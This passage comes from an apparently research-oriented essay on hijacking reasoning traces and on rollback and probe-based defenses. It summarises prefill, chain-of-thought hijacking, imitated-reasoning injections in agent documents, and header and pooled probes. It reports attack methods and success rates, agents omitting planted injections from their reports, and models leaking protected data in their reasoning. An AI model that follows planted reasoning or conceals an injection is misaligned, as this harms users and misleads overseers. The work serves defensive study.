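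*Developing Theoretical Foundations for Runtime Enforcement* (Cassar, 2018) separates enforcement, which prevents a violation, from adaptation, which limits the damage afterwards. Deleting harmful text is enforcement if no one has seen it yet, but only adaptation once the interface has streamed it to a user.

In *Monitor-Based Runtime Assurance for Temporal Logic Specifications* (Abate, Feron and Coogan, 2019), a high-performance controller may leave the region where a simple backup controller can guarantee safety, but only if a simulation of its next moves shows a way back. Otherwise the backup takes over. In a physical system, a monitor may recognise an approaching violation too late to avoid it. In a reasoning trace, however, the software can discard text at any point until an action takes effect outside the trace. That is a reason to tolerate a questionable sentence for a while but require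 a clean check before the assistant sends anything.

### Rollback recovery

Returning to an earlier state is standard practice for long computations. Young (1974), in *A first order approximation to the optimum checkpoint interval*, describes periodically saving enough information to restart a job from the last save after a failure. Saving more often reduces the work that must be repeated but increases the time spent saving.

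The derivation in *A survey on checkpointing strategies* (Bautista-Gomez, Benoit and colleagues, 2024) takes a few lines. Let $C$ be the time needed to save a checkpoint, $\mu$ the mean time between failures, and $W$ the amount of work between checkpoints. Saving costs a fraction $C/W$ of the time. A failure strikes on average halfway through a segment, so repeated work costs about $W/2\mu$. The sum is smallest when the two costs are equal, which gives Young's formula:

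$$W = \sqrt{2\mu C}.$$

Aupy, Benoit and colleagues (2013), in *On the Combination of Silent Error Detection and Checkpointing*, consider a machine with 100,000 components, each of which fails about once a century, so the machine fails every 8.76 hours. If a save takes ten minutes, the best interval between saves is around 100 minutes.

Young's formula is for crashes, which are detected immediately. A silent error, such as a hijack, corrupts the data while the program keeps running and is detected only at the next check. The whole segment is then lost, rather than half of it on average, and the best interval becomes $\sqrt{\mu(V+C)}$, where $V$ is the time a check takes.

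Suppose one reasoning trace in 1,000 is hijacked and each trace has 10,000 tokens, so that $\mu$ is ten million tokens. The KV cache makes $C$ almost zero, and a trial continuation takes 20 tokens. The formula then gives an interval of about 14,000 tokens between checks, which is strange because a whole trace is shorter than that.

The answer is strange because the formula counts only wasted computation, and leaking a price list does far more harm than discarding a few thousand tokens. If each token in a contaminated segment does $H$ times as much harm as wasting one token of computation, the best interval shrinks to $\sqrt{\mu V/H}$. Checking every 100 tokens is optimal when $H$ is 20,000. That value is plausible for an assistant with access to confidential files but hard to defend for a model doing algebra homework.

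Attacks are also less random than hardware failures, since someone who finds a prompt that works will presumably use it again. Supercomputer failures cluster too, though to a lesser degree, because one failure often triggers others. Bautista-Gomez and colleagues describe schemes that use one checkpoint interval in normal conditions and another during a burst of failures. A monitor for reasoning traces could likewise check more often after a first alarm or after the model reads an outside document.

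### Contaminated checkpoints

Detection takes time, so the latest checkpoint may already contain the error. *Recomputation Enabled Efficient Checkpointing* (2017) describes the simplest case, in which an error occurs just before a checkpoint and the system detects it just after. The system then has to return to the previous checkpoint. If detection never takes longer than the interval between checkpoints, keeping the two most recent ones is enough.

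When detection is slower, saving more often can raise the risk that no clean checkpoint is left. In the example from Aupy and colleagues, the machine keeps only its three latest checkpoints, and errors take about 18 minutes to detect on average. Over a ten-day job, the risk of finding no clean checkpoint is about 0.04%. If saving becomes ten times faster, Young's formula recommends an interval of less than 35 minutes, and the risk rises to about 50% because the three checkpoints cover a much shorter period. *Optimal Checkpoint Interval with Availability as an Objective Function* (2024) similarly finds that when detection takes longer than the usual interval, the best interval is slightly longer than the detection time.

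A system with a KV cache can avoid this by keeping every position, at least until the trace ends, but it must still decide how far back to go. Aupy and colleagues run a check just before each save, so the last saved state is always correct if the check is perfect. Suppose instead that each check detects a hijack with probability $d$, independently of the others. The latest position to pass a check is contaminated if the first check after the hijack missed it, which happens with probability $1-d$. Going back $m$ passed checks lowers the probability of restarting from a contaminated position to $(1-d)^m$. At 90% detection, the probability is 10% for one step back and 1% for two, but the second step discards another 100 tokens of work that may be good. At 50% detection, the probability is still 12.5% after three steps back.

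The system can also test earlier positions after the alarm. Aupy and colleagues suggest a binary search, which would find the last clean position among 100 in about seven checks. But a single wrong verdict sends the search in the wrong direction, and a self-monitor that missed the hijack once is likely to pass the same contaminated prefix again.

If an attacker prefilled the model's turn from its first token, every checkpoint in the trace comes after the tampering, so there is no clean position to return to. The system then has to discard the entire turn and start again from the user's request. This works only if the software knows where the model's own text should have begun and the attacker doesn't control that software. Someone running an open-weight model, for example, can switch the rollback off.

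### Restarting with the same inputs

A clean restart doesn't help if the cause of the failure is still present. Lowell, Chandra and Chen (2000) studied this problem in ordinary programs in *Exploring Failure Transparency and the Limits of Generic Recovery*. A recovery system has to save enough state that the user never notices a failure, but discard enough that the program doesn't fail the same way again. For application faults, they found that these two requirements conflicted more than 90% of the time.

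Their explanation depends on which events can change when the program runs again. Timing and scheduling vary from run to run, so a restart may avoid a bug that depends on them. User input counts as fixed, because nobody can rely on the user to type something else. If a fixed input leads to the crash, recovery from any state saved just before that input can fail. Systems that record inputs and replay them after a restart have the same weakness. These log-based protocols are one of the two main families in *A Survey of Rollback-Recovery Protocols in Message-Passing Systems* (Elnozahy, Alvisi and colleagues).

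A reasoning model's prompt and any documents it has read are fixed, and the variation comes from random sampling. The long-reasoning prompts of Zhao and colleagues will still be there after a rollback, and so will the supplier's message with its planted thought. If the software always picks the most probable token, the model will write the same text again.

Unlimited retries can even help the attacker. Suppose a prompt hijacks 99% of runs, and a monitor catches 90% of the hijacked runs and never raises a false alarm. If the system halts at the first alarm, the attack succeeds 9.9% of the time. If it restarts until some run passes, the final answer is harmful with probability

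$$\frac{0.99 \times 0.1}{0.99 \times 0.1 + 0.01} \approx 91\%,$$

because the runs that pass are mostly the hijacked ones that the monitor missed. A single restart, with a halt if the second run also raises an alarm, gives 19%.

The result changes if the system does something different on the second attempt. If an intervention cuts the hijack rate to 10% for that attempt, a single restart lets through 11% of attacks, hardly more than halting does. The restart also produces an answer from an unhijacked run 81% of the time, compared with 1% for halting. Nearly all the value of rollback against a bad prompt therefore comes from changing something before the second attempt.

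Recent methods differ in what they change after an alarm and where they return. *CARE* (2025) intervenes when it regenerates the text, for example by having the model reflect on the problem. *Latent Phase-Shift Rollback* (2026), which targets reasoning errors, adds a correction to the output of one of the model's layers. *Do Uncertainty Signals Help?* (2026) applies rollback to program code. Its system normally returns to a point near the failure, but after more than two consecutive failures there, it goes back to the statement containing the token the model was least certain about.

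### Deleting the bad text or leaving it visible

After an alarm, the system can erase the bad passage from the model's context or leave it there and have the model continue. CARE erases it. CARE keeps the newest tokens in a buffer, where a separate guard model checks them. If the guard model raises an alarm, CARE empties the buffer and cuts the KV cache back by the same number of tokens. Later text can't depend on the erased passage, but anything harmful from before the buffer stays in the context, so the buffer has to be longer than the usual detection delay. Latent Phase-Shift Rollback erases only the latest token, which would be far too little for a monitor that checks every 100 tokens.

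*Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback* (2026) takes the other approach. The model learns to write a special token that gives the number of tokens to retract. The software removes those tokens from what the user sees but keeps them in the KV cache, so the model still has the retracted passage in its context as it continues.

Leaving the text in place lets the model identify the mistake and argue against it. If the false permission is deleted with no record, the model may reread the supplier's message and reach the same conclusion. But visible text continues to influence every later token, and the model may still act on a claim it has just retracted. The better choice probably depends on the source of the error. A model's own faulty step is worth keeping if the model can explain what was wrong with it, but an inserted instruction is safer to delete because the model can learn little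 from it.

A system could also replace the passage with a short, fixed note saying that the system discarded an earlier draft because of an unauthorised instruction. The note warns the model without repeating the instruction and gives the assistant something to report to the user. Ordinary code should write the note, since a summary by the hijacked model could put the false permission back into the context.

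## Experiments that tamper with reasoning and measure unaided recovery

Before building a defense, Peng and colleagues tested whether reasoning models recover from a bad start without help. They collected the reasoning traces that DSQwen-1.5B, the least safe model in the test, wrote for 313 harmful prompts. They then placed the first 200 words of each trace in other models' traces and had GPT-4o judge the resulting answers. A second run used the first 200 words from DSQwen-32B, a safer model. DeepSeek trained the models whose names begin with "DS" to imitate its larger R1 model. Qwen3-4B comes from another family with different training.

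| Model continuing the trace | Safety score, no insertion | Start from DSQwen-1.5B | Start from DSQwen-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| DSQwen-1.5B | 14.01 | 13.31 | 51.12 |
| DSQwen-7B | 35.94 | 20.77 | 63.58 |
| DSLlama-8B | 57.83 | 45.05 | 71.24 |
| DSQwen-14B | 67.75 | 47.59 | 69.33 |
| DSQwen-32B | 72.20 | 35.14 | 74.44 |
| Qwen3-4B | 95.21 | 76.68 | 84.35 |

Inserting the weak model's reasoning lowered the safety scores of the other four DS models by an average of 21 points, a mean relative drop of 36.4%. DSQwen-32B's score fell the most, although it was the safest DS model on its own. Inserting text seems to do little damage by itself, since the two donor models' scores barely changed when they continued from their own earlier text.

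Reasoning from DSQwen-32B raised the other four DS models' scores by 91.7% on average. Most of that gain comes from DSQwen-1.5B, whose score more than tripled from a very low base, while DSQwen-14B gained less than two points.

Qwen3-4B's score fell with both donors, by 19.5% with the weak model's reasoning and by 11.4% with the safer model's. The safer donor, DSQwen-32B, is safe only compared with the other DS models and scores 72.20 on its own, so Qwen3-4B was continuing from reasoning worse than its own in both runs. In all ten cases where a model continued another model's reasoning, its score landed between its own usual score and the donor's. The five models that received the weak reasoning moved between 23% and 69% of the way towards the donor's score, so they recovered on some prompts and followed the bad start on others. An unfamiliar writing style may also have hurt Qwen3-4B. The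 experiment can't rule that out, because no donor was safer than Qwen3-4B.

### How much inserted text it takes

Zhang and colleagues inserted the opening of a harmful answer, rather than reasoning, and varied its length. On a standard set of harmful requests, undefended models refused nearly 100% of the time with no insertion and less than 10% of the time after 25 inserted tokens. Claude Sonnet 4's refusal rate fell more slowly, but it was below 25% after 100 tokens. With 500 inserted tokens, Gemma 2 9B refused at most 1.3% of requests on each of four datasets.

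The researchers searched only the next 50 tokens for stock refusal phrases, so a model that refused later, or changed direction without using one of those phrases, would count as a failure. The figures also don't measure how quickly a reasoning trace goes bad, because a model partway through its trace can still reconsider, unlike one that has finished deliberating and is partway through its answer.

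Struppek and colleagues, at the research non-profit FAR.AI, tested that case too. They ran their 23 prefill strategies on 50 open-weight models, using 179 unambiguously harmful requests. For most reasoning models, they placed the prefill at the start of the trace. At least one strategy succeeded on nearly every request for most of the large recent models, and on 75% of requests for the more resistant Qwen3-Next Thinking. Larger models were generally no harder to attack than smaller ones.

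Some models eventually fail without prefill if an attacker keeps trying. The researchers made 115 attempts per request without prefill, the same number as with prefill, and DeepSeek-R1 produced harmful output for 83% of requests. Prefill therefore explains only part of its failure rate.

In several model families, including DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3, the harmful material appeared almost entirely in the trace, and the answer that followed was often a refusal. Struppek and colleagues count these runs as successful attacks because the traces contained well-organised instructions or working code. This makes sense for open-weight models, whose operators can read the trace. If a hosted assistant hid its trace from users, the same run would count as a late recovery.

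GPT-OSS 120B did much better. Prefill in its trace succeeded on only 25% of requests, and the model usually explained why the request was not allowed and then refused. Success rose to at least 99% when the prefill skipped the trace and began the answer directly. It reached 92.2% when the prefill imitated the model's safety analysis but concluded that the request was allowed. GPT-OSS seems to recover by carrying out its usual safety check after the insertion, and to fail when the inserted text makes that check look finished.

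### When the attacker supplies the safety check

Developers train several recent models to reason about safety rules before answering, an approach called a reasoning-based guardrail. In *Strong but Brittle*, Chen, Han and colleagues (2025) attacked such models only through the user's message. Some attacks led the model to skip its safety reasoning, and others replaced that reasoning with a version that served the attacker. Success rates reached 90% across five benchmarks totaling 1,883 harmful requests. The researchers judged only the final answers, so these figures don't include cases where the model wrote something harmful in its trace and then refused.

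One of their attacks used text found by an optimisation program to make models skip the safety check, even though the text contained none of the special markers that separate reasoning from answers. Filtering these markers out of user input would therefore not solve the problem, because the models have learned to treat other signals as the end of reasoning too.

H-CoT, which Kuo and colleagues published in early 2025, also adds imitation reasoning to the prompt so that the model skips its own safety justification. When Zhao and colleagues compared it with their own attack, H-CoT succeeded on 60% of requests with Gemini 2.5 Pro, 65% with o4-mini and 66% with Grok 3 Mini, but only 11% with Claude Sonnet 4.

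### Long reasoning and a fading refusal signal

Claude Sonnet 4 resisted imitation reasoning but was still vulnerable to Chain-of-Thought Hijacking, the attack Zhao and colleagues proposed. The attack combines a harmful request with a demanding but harmless puzzle, so the model itself writes a long stretch of benign reasoning before it deals with the request. On 100 harmful requests, the attack succeeded 94% of the time on Claude Sonnet 4, 94% on o4-mini, 99% on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 100% on Grok 3 Mini. Another model revised the prompts in response to the target's replies, so these rates apply to a persistent attacker.

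Zhao and colleagues call their proposed mechanism refusal dilution. Earlier research had found that refusal depends largely on one direction in a model's hidden states, and Zhao and colleagues found such a direction in the reasoning model Qwen3-14B. Removing it raised compliance with harmful requests from 11% to 91%, and adding it cut compliance with harmless requests from 94% to 1%.

They then kept the puzzle and varied only the amount of puzzle reasoning before the reply, from 1,000 to 47,000 tokens. As the reasoning grew, the refusal signal weakened for harmful requests but changed little for harmless ones. The model's attention, the weights that determine how much each earlier token contributes to the next one, also shifted from the harmful request towards the puzzle. Disabling the components where this shift was strongest weakened the refusal signal more than disabling randomly chosen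 ones.

This evidence links longer reasoning to a weaker signal, and the signal to refusal, mainly in one open model. The researchers could not read the hidden states of the four closed models, so the evidence can't establish how much of the attack's success on them comes from dilution. The puzzle also disguises the request, so a model may comply because it doesn't recognise the harm. A pilot study on another open model, s1-32B, gives more direct evidence about length. The model complied with 27% of harmful requests when the researchers cut its reasoning to a placeholder, 51% at its natural length, and 80% when the prompt encouraged extended reasoning. With GPT-5-mini, the effort setting made no clear difference, with success rates of 72%, 76% and 68% at minimal, low and high effort, on only 50 requests.

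If the mechanism is right, a self-monitoring check that depends on the same refusal signal would be weakest late in a long trace, when it is needed.

### Imitated thoughts in agents

The agent experiment by Illendula and colleagues closely resembles the email assistant's situation. A user asks an agent to summarise a business document that contains a passage planted by an attacker. The attacker wants the agent either to open a remote connection that exposes secret files or to put a backdoor into shared code. The researchers wrote the passage in three styles: the target model's reasoning, another model's reasoning, and ordinary instructions like a user's. They ran each combination 50 times and counted an attack as successful only when the agent completed the whole malicious task.

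The table gives success rates with reasoning markers around the passage, followed by the rates without them.

| Voice of the planted passage | MiniMax-M2.5, remote access | MiniMax-M2.5, backdoor | GLM-5.2, remote access | GLM-5.2, backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.5's reasoning | 42% / 8% | 50% / 10% | 0% / 0% | 2% / 0% |
| GLM-5.2's reasoning | 20% / 6% | 14% / 2% | 16% / 2% | 0% / 0% |
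| User's instructions | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |

The injection failed in all 400 runs that used the user's voice, and the agent nearly always warned the user about the passage. It disclosed the most effective passages less often. When the passage imitated MiniMax-M2.5's own reasoning style inside markers, the model's final response left out the injection in 71% of runs for one task and 68% for the other. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) reports similar omissions in a simpler setting. Researchers inserted reasoning that changed models' answers, then asked the models to explain the change. For the most extreme hints, the models failed to mention the inserted reasoning over 90% of the time.

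The role confusion that Ye and colleagues described is a natural explanation, though the markers mattered as well as the style. Removing them cut success on MiniMax-M2.5 to about a fifth. Illendula and colleagues acknowledge a confound. They made the imitated thoughts by having each model work through the malicious task and copying its trace, so the passages contained both the model's style and a plan it had already found workable. The plan may account for some of the success.

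Liu, Tang and Tung (*Reasoning Hijacking*, 2026) measured the contribution of fabricated reasoning more directly. They added false decision criteria to emails, comments and reviews that a model had to classify, without asking it to do anything forbidden. Qwen3-4B reversed 92.7% of its correct spam decisions when the added text included fabricated reasoning that applied the criteria, and 59.2% when it gave only the criteria. The gap was about as large for toxic comments and larger for negative reviews. Some of the gap may come from length, since the version with reasoning was almost four times as long.

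In a separate chat experiment, Illendula and colleagues asked three models to protect 150 fictional customer records, and 629 of 6,000 attempts leaked data. About a fifth of those leaks appeared only in the reasoning trace. Some models concluded that they were probably under attack but still wrote out the protected data while reasoning about it.

### Recognising a bad thought and continuing with it

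*How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?* (Yang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) studied the gap between noticing an unhelpful thought and recovering from it. It tested five DeepSeek-distilled models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, on questions in mathematics, science and coding. It used four kinds of unhelpful thought: rambling with no content, reasoning about an unrelated question, reasoning about a slightly altered version of the question, and an attempt at the right question that ended in a wrong answer.

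In the identification test, a model saw the question and the thought and judged whether the thought was useful. Most models did well except on wrong solutions, and the large ones identified unrelated reasoning almost perfectly. In the recovery test, the researchers placed the same thoughts at the start of the model's own trace and let it continue. Accuracy fell for every kind of thought, by as much as 92% of its original level. Unrelated reasoning was among the most damaging, although it was one of the easiest to identify.

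The two tests differ in whose trace contains the thought, and only the identification test told the model which kind of fault to look for. A model continuing a trace has to decide to check without being prompted. Yang and colleagues tested whether a reminder would help by adding an instruction to find and correct mistakes, and accuracy changed by −5 to +2 percentage points. Ending the inserted thought with a sentence expressing doubt worked better, raising accuracy by 15 to 34 points for wrong solutions and full-length reasoning about an altered question. Even then, accuracy on those two kinds reached at most about half its normal level.

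The traces suggest why. The researchers read 30 traces in which the 70B model failed after a short piece of unrelated reasoning. In 29 of them, the model re-examined its work at least once, but it checked steps within the unrelated problem and did not notice that it was solving the wrong one. In 16 of 30 successful cases, it went back to the original question and saw the mismatch. The email assistant would fail in the same way if it checked that it had attached the right price list but not whether it should send one at all.

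Larger models were better at identification but not at this kind of recovery. After a short piece of unrelated reasoning, the smallest model scored 1.3 times as high as the largest, and larger models in two other families also had no advantage. When the researchers inserted harmful requests into the trace while the model was answering a harmless question, the smallest model in each family was also the least likely to produce harmful output. When the attack came through the user's message instead, the larger DeepSeek-distilled models were more robust, so a model's resistance to one route of attack is little evidence of its resistance to another.

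*Process or Result?* (Cui, Hooi and colleagues, 2025), an earlier and much smaller study, found that warnings have limited effect. The researchers altered the final figure in otherwise correct calculations and showed these to models as their own previous thinking, mostly within the prompt. On six word problems, two of the five models fully adopted the altered figures even after a warning that the earlier thinking was wrong. DeepSeek-R1 improved somewhat with the warning, but resisted fully only when the researchers also wrote the opening of its output.

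### Disturbances that models usually survive

A larger study, *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (von Recum, Girrbach and Akata, 2026), reached a much more favourable result. It altered the traces of nine open-weight models at five points, from 10% to 90% of the way through, using seven kinds of change. Two were harmless (a correct step from another model and a paraphrase of the reasoning so far), two added noise (random characters and a paragraph from Wikipedia), and three misled the model (a wrong step, a false fact and the start of unrelated reasoning). The model then continued eight times from each altered trace, and counted as robust if most continuations reached the correct answer.

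Most models were close to perfect on mathematics, and results on science and logic were similar. The smallest model did worst, and early disturbances did more damage than late ones. The two strongest models stayed above 99% accuracy even after five inserted wrong steps, separated by their own reasoning.

Expressions of doubt seem to contribute to recovery. They appeared in 15.3% of sentences in undisturbed traces and became more common straight after a disturbance, then returned to normal within about five sentences. Paraphrasing preserved the content but removed much of the hesitation, and the share of sentences expressing doubt in the continuation fell to 7.6%. Although paraphrasing added no errors, it reduced accuracy more consistently than any other change. A confident style may therefore make self-correction less likely even when the content is sound, and attackers can choose to write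 in that style.

Adding a single word of hesitation helped most after unrelated reasoning. On logic problems, it raised robustness by 20.5 percentage points when the unrelated reasoning was inserted early, but by about one point after a wrong step or a false fact. Recovery also took extra reasoning. Inserting Wikipedia text made the rest of the trace more than three times as long on average, though two models account for much of that increase. The other seven needed between 53% and 167% more text.

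### Why recovery differs so much

Some of the contrast between these studies comes from how much of the model's own reasoning they kept. Yang and colleagues replaced the beginning of the trace, so the model started by reading someone else's account of the task. In most conditions, von Recum and colleagues changed a single step and left the earlier reasoning intact, typically including the model's restatement of the problem. The model could then compare any unrelated text that followed with its own earlier reasoning. They also used only problems that all nine models had already solved, so each model was capable of reaching the correct answer.

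Whether the inserted text conflicts with the task also matters. A paragraph about history doesn't fit into an algebra problem, and a false fact may contradict the next calculation. Reasoning that agrees to a harmful request is consistent with what the user asked for and conflicts only with the model's safety training, which is a weaker guide once the trace has passed the point where the model usually refuses. In the study by Struppek and colleagues, most prefill strategies reduced the Qwen3-Next models' accuracy on mathematics problems little or not at all, although prefill succeeded against the same models on most harmful requests. Text that promises to help already supports the correct behavior on a mathematics problem.

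Being good at the task helps a model recover in mathematics, but it may not help in safety. Von Recum and colleagues had one model continue a disturbed trace that another had begun. Whichever model had started the trace, QwQ-32B succeeded on 97–99% of problems and a 1.5B model on 65–67%. In Peng and colleagues' safety experiment, the model that wrote the opening mattered much more, and the relatively capable DSQwen-32B lost half its safety score. The comparison isn't exact, because all the mathematics traces, including the weak model's, came from successful solutions, whereas the weak model's reasoning about harmful requests was usually bad.

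Training may explain part of this difference. Peng and colleagues note that reinforcement learning commonly rewards only the final answer, and that the model usually starts from its own reasoning during training. During mathematics training, a model makes many mistakes and is rewarded when it corrects them, but safety training probably gives it few chances to turn back from a harmful start. This explanation is plausible, but none of these comparisons tests it separately from other possible causes.

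In the agent results, recovery also depended on who appeared to be speaking. The agents could recognise the malicious task, as their warnings to users showed, but some carried it out when it looked like their own reasoning. This resembles the identification gap that Yang and colleagues found, but differs importantly in that the planted text arrived in a document rather than in the model's turn.

### What insertion can establish about real attacks

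A model continues a prefix the same way no matter who wrote it, so researchers can insert a prefix that an attack really produces, keep the same prompt, and accurately measure what follows. The method can therefore show that reasoning causes an outcome. It can also measure recovery from states that a model would rarely reach by itself, without the enormous number of samples otherwise needed to find them.

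What it leaves out is how often an attacker can bring about such a state. Let $q$ be the probability that an attack produces a bad prefix, and $r$ the probability that the model then recovers. The probability of harm through that route is

$$q\,(1-r).$$

Prefill sets $q$ to 1, so these experiments measure only $1-r$. If a model recovers from a bad prefix 10% of the time, an attacker who can write to its trace succeeds 90% of the time. An outsider who can produce the same prefix in only 5% of attempts succeeds in 4.5% of attempts. The success rates for Chain-of-Thought Hijacking and for planted documents already include both factors, so they are closer to the risk to a deployed system, at least from an attacker with the same knowledge and number of attempts.

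Recovery rates also depend on which prefixes the researchers choose. Text from a weaker model or an encyclopedia may stand out and prompt the model to question it. In the study by von Recum and colleagues, even a correct step from another model could make the model pause and recheck. A model may be less likely to doubt reasoning it produced itself, so tests with foreign text could overestimate how often it recovers from its own errors. Tests could also underestimate recovery from prompt-based attacks if the prefill replaces the opening of the trace, because this removes the model's own initial reading of the request, which such attacks usually leave in place.

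Recovery rates measured on openly harmful requests are also weak evidence of how often a model would recover when the request is innocent. In most prefill experiments, the user's request is openly harmful, so the model has a good reason to refuse if it looks back. In the email assistant's case, the request is innocent and only the inserted permission is wrong. Rereading the request would not reveal any harm, so the assistant would have to notice that nobody gave the permission.

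## Experiments that add checks during generation

Yang and colleagues found that telling a model in advance to look for mistakes barely helps it recover. Software can instead interrupt generation at set points and get a verdict on the reasoning each time. Several recent methods work similarly without changing the model's weights, so an operator could add them to a model already in use.

### Reopening the assistant's turn

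Safety training teaches chat models to decide at the very start of their turn whether to refuse. A few fixed tokens, called the assistant header, mark where that turn begins. Any-Depth Alignment, a method from Zhang and colleagues, makes use of this learned behavior by inserting the same tokens in the middle of an answer.

In the written check, the software looks for a refusal in the 20 tokens after the header. In the probe version, the model processes only the header, and a linear probe classifies the hidden state at one header token in one layer. For Gemma 2 9B, the probe uses the token that names the speaker, at layer 23.

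The written check needs no training or access to hidden states, so Zhang and colleagues could test it on Claude Sonnet 4 by sending an extra assistant message that imitated the header. As they inserted longer harmful answers, the undefended model's refusal rate fell to between 0% and 15%. With the check, the model refused at least 90% of the time at every length. Anthropic could add this check to newer Claude models, but customers could not, because those models reject requests that end in an assistant turn.

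### Why the header gives a clearer signal

A probe could instead read the newest token of the answer, which would not require inserting anything. To compare the two positions, Zhang and colleagues collected 22,000 harmless responses and 11,000 harmful ones, cut each to 500 tokens, and recorded hidden states every 25 tokens. They trained linear probes to separate harmful from harmless text. Probes on the header reached over 99.5% accuracy on held-out examples across the model families they tested. Probes on the newest token did consistently worse.

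The gap grew with the length of the response. Right after the prompt, the hidden states of harmful and harmless conversations overlapped. Later in the response, the header states in Llama 3.1 8B separated into two clear groups, while the newest-token states became more mixed.

A likely reason is that the model predicts different things at the two positions. Halfway through a sentence, it mostly has to predict the next word, so the hidden state describes the local phrase. After the header, it has to predict how a new reply will begin, and safety training has made that depend on whether the conversation is harmful. The hidden state at the header therefore has to summarise everything before it.

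Two further tests fit this explanation. In the first, a newline gave a much weaker signal than the header's special tokens or even the bare word "assistant". In the second, internal features linked to refusal in Gemma 2 stayed almost inactive throughout a harmful passage and became active at the inserted header. The second test is only an illustration, because it shows one prompt and uses an analysis tool trained on a different version of the model.

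### Results after 500 harmful tokens

For the main experiment, Zhang and colleagues needed long harmful answers, which safety-trained models rarely write. They fine-tuned a GPT model to comply with harmful requests and had it answer the requests in four standard datasets. Its answers averaged more than 3,500 tokens. They then inserted the first part of each answer, up to 2,500 tokens, as a prefill. The table gives refusal rates for Gemma 2 9B after 500 inserted tokens. The self-examination prompt is an older defense that asks the model whether its previous response was harmful. The last column covers XSTest, a set of harmless requests containing alarming words.

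| Defense | AdvBench | JailbreakBench | HEx-PHI | StrongREJECT | XSTest (false refusals) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4% | 0.0% | 1.3% | 0.0% | 14.0% |
| Self-examination prompt | 99.2% | 95.0% | 95.0% | 98.7% | 20.6% |
| Written check | 90.8% | 85.0% | 79.2% | 93.6% | 6.2% |
| Probe | 100.0% | 100.0% | 99.7% | 100.0% | 0.4% |

The probe stayed close to 100% at every length and on every open model tested, including gpt-oss-120b and a DeepSeek-distilled reasoning model. The written check was weaker on models with less safety training, such as the DeepSeek one. A probe check took about 25 milliseconds, roughly as long as generating one token, and that time barely changed for responses up to 10,000 tokens.

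In the XSTest column, the first row counts the model's own refusals, while the others count only the alarms that each check raised. This makes the checks look better than having no defense, but a check can't undo the model's own refusals. Depending on how much the alarms overlap with those refusals, a user of the complete system would see false refusals on 20.6% to 34.6% of these requests with the self-examination prompt, 14.0% to 20.2% with the written check, and 14.0% to 14.4% with the probe, which still adds the fewest.

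The increase in refusal rate from 0.4% to 100% also compares different events. For the undefended model, a refusal means a stock phrase within the next 50 tokens, while for the probe, it means an alarm from a classifier, without any written refusal.

A more serious concern is that the probe may have reached its near-perfect score partly by recognising the style of the fine-tuned GPT model. That model wrote both the inserted answers and the harmful examples used to train the probe, while the harmless examples came from other collections. A fairer test would have the model under attack write the harmful text itself.

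### When the model writes the harmful text

Zhang and colleagues ran such a test with four established attacks that automatically search for prompts that break a model's refusal. The checks ran every 25 tokens. The table gives attack success rates averaged over the four attacks, each tested on 50 AdvBench requests.

| Model | No check | Self-examination prompt | Written check | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
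| Llama 2 7B | 47.0% | 2.0% | 4.5% | 1.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 72.0% | 0.5% | 7.5% | 2.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 76.5% | 0.5% | 19.5% | 2.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 95.0% | 62.5% | 31.5% | 5.0% |
| Ministral 8B | 98.0% | 35.0% | 60.0% | 2.0% |

The probe still did well, so its performance can't come only from recognising the GPT model's style. On the first three models, asking outright worked about as well as the probe, with a difference of at most three successful attacks out of 200. On Qwen and Ministral, which had the highest attack success rates without a check, both methods that rely on the model's words let through at least 30% of attacks, while the probe let through at most 5%. The methods that rely on the model's words seem to need a model that refuses readily, whereas the probe can use information that the model doesn't act on.

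The probe became less reliable when the model was trained further. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma 2 on ordinary, harmless instructions, as many developers do, and kept the original probe. It still caught more than 99% of inserted harmful answers after 1,000 training steps. But the success rate of one prompt attack, AutoDAN, rose from 2% to 34% after 100 steps and to 50% after 500. An attack counted as successful if no check raised an alarm, so some of the successes may be runs where the retrained model wrote nothing very harmful. Even so, the results are a reason not to judge a probe by inserted text alone. An operator who fine-tunes a model should retest the probe on text that the new version writes.

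### Why self-examination fails on reasoning models

Asking Gemma 2 whether its answer was harmful worked very well, but the same prompt was ineffective on reasoning models. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to such models needing long generations to produce good output. When asked a question, a reasoning model usually starts a new reasoning trace, so a short check is likely to end before the model reaches a verdict.

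Letting the model reason more before each verdict would take a lot of compute. If each verdict took 500 tokens of reasoning and the checks ran every 100 tokens, the system would write five times as much text for the checks as for the trace. This reasoning would also have the hijacked passage in its context, so it could go wrong in the same way as the original.

The header-based checks avoid most of this. The probe doesn't need the model to write anything. For gpt-oss-120b, the inserted header includes the marker that opens the final answer, so the model goes straight to a reply without reasoning. But this means the model can't think about a difficult case. A quick check probably works better for openly dangerous content than for a question such as whether the email assistant had permission to send a file.

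### Following a probe along the reasoning trace

Zhang and colleagues ran their tests on harmful answers, where the text is usually explicit. A check on a reasoning trace is useful if it predicts what the answer will be. In *Monitoring the Internal Monologue*, Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues (2026) tested whether a probe could predict harmful final answers from seven open reasoning models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. The probe gives a harmfulness score at every token of the prompt and the reasoning trace.

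They also found that the newest token is a poor place to read. Its score moved by 0.26 on average from one token to the next, on a scale from 0 to 1, so the verdict depended heavily on when the system happened to look. Instead of inserting a header, they pooled information over the whole trace so far. The probe transforms each hidden state $h_i$ into a shorter vector $\phi(h_i)$ and keeps the largest value that each coordinate has reached:

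$$u_t = \max_{1 \le i \le t} \phi(h_i).$$

A linear classifier then scores $u_t$. The score can fall as well as rise, because some coordinates count as evidence of harm and others as evidence against it.

The study measured how often a probe scores a harmful case higher than a harmless one, where guessing would give 50%. Averaged over the models and four ways of preparing the training data, the figure was 92.5% with this kind of pooling, 91.3% with a running average, and 72.0% with the newest token alone. The two pooled versions would probably differ more on a late hijack, because a 50-token passage inserted into a 5,000-token trace makes up 1% of the average but can set a new maximum.

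A probe like this doesn't need many sample traces from the model it will monitor. Training it on existing labelled conversations, placed in a template for judging whether the content is harmful, worked almost as well as training it on the model's own reasoning. These probes have 46 to 86 million parameters, many more than the one in Any-Depth Alignment. A simpler version with one linear layer per model layer scored about one percentage point lower on the three models where the researchers tried it.

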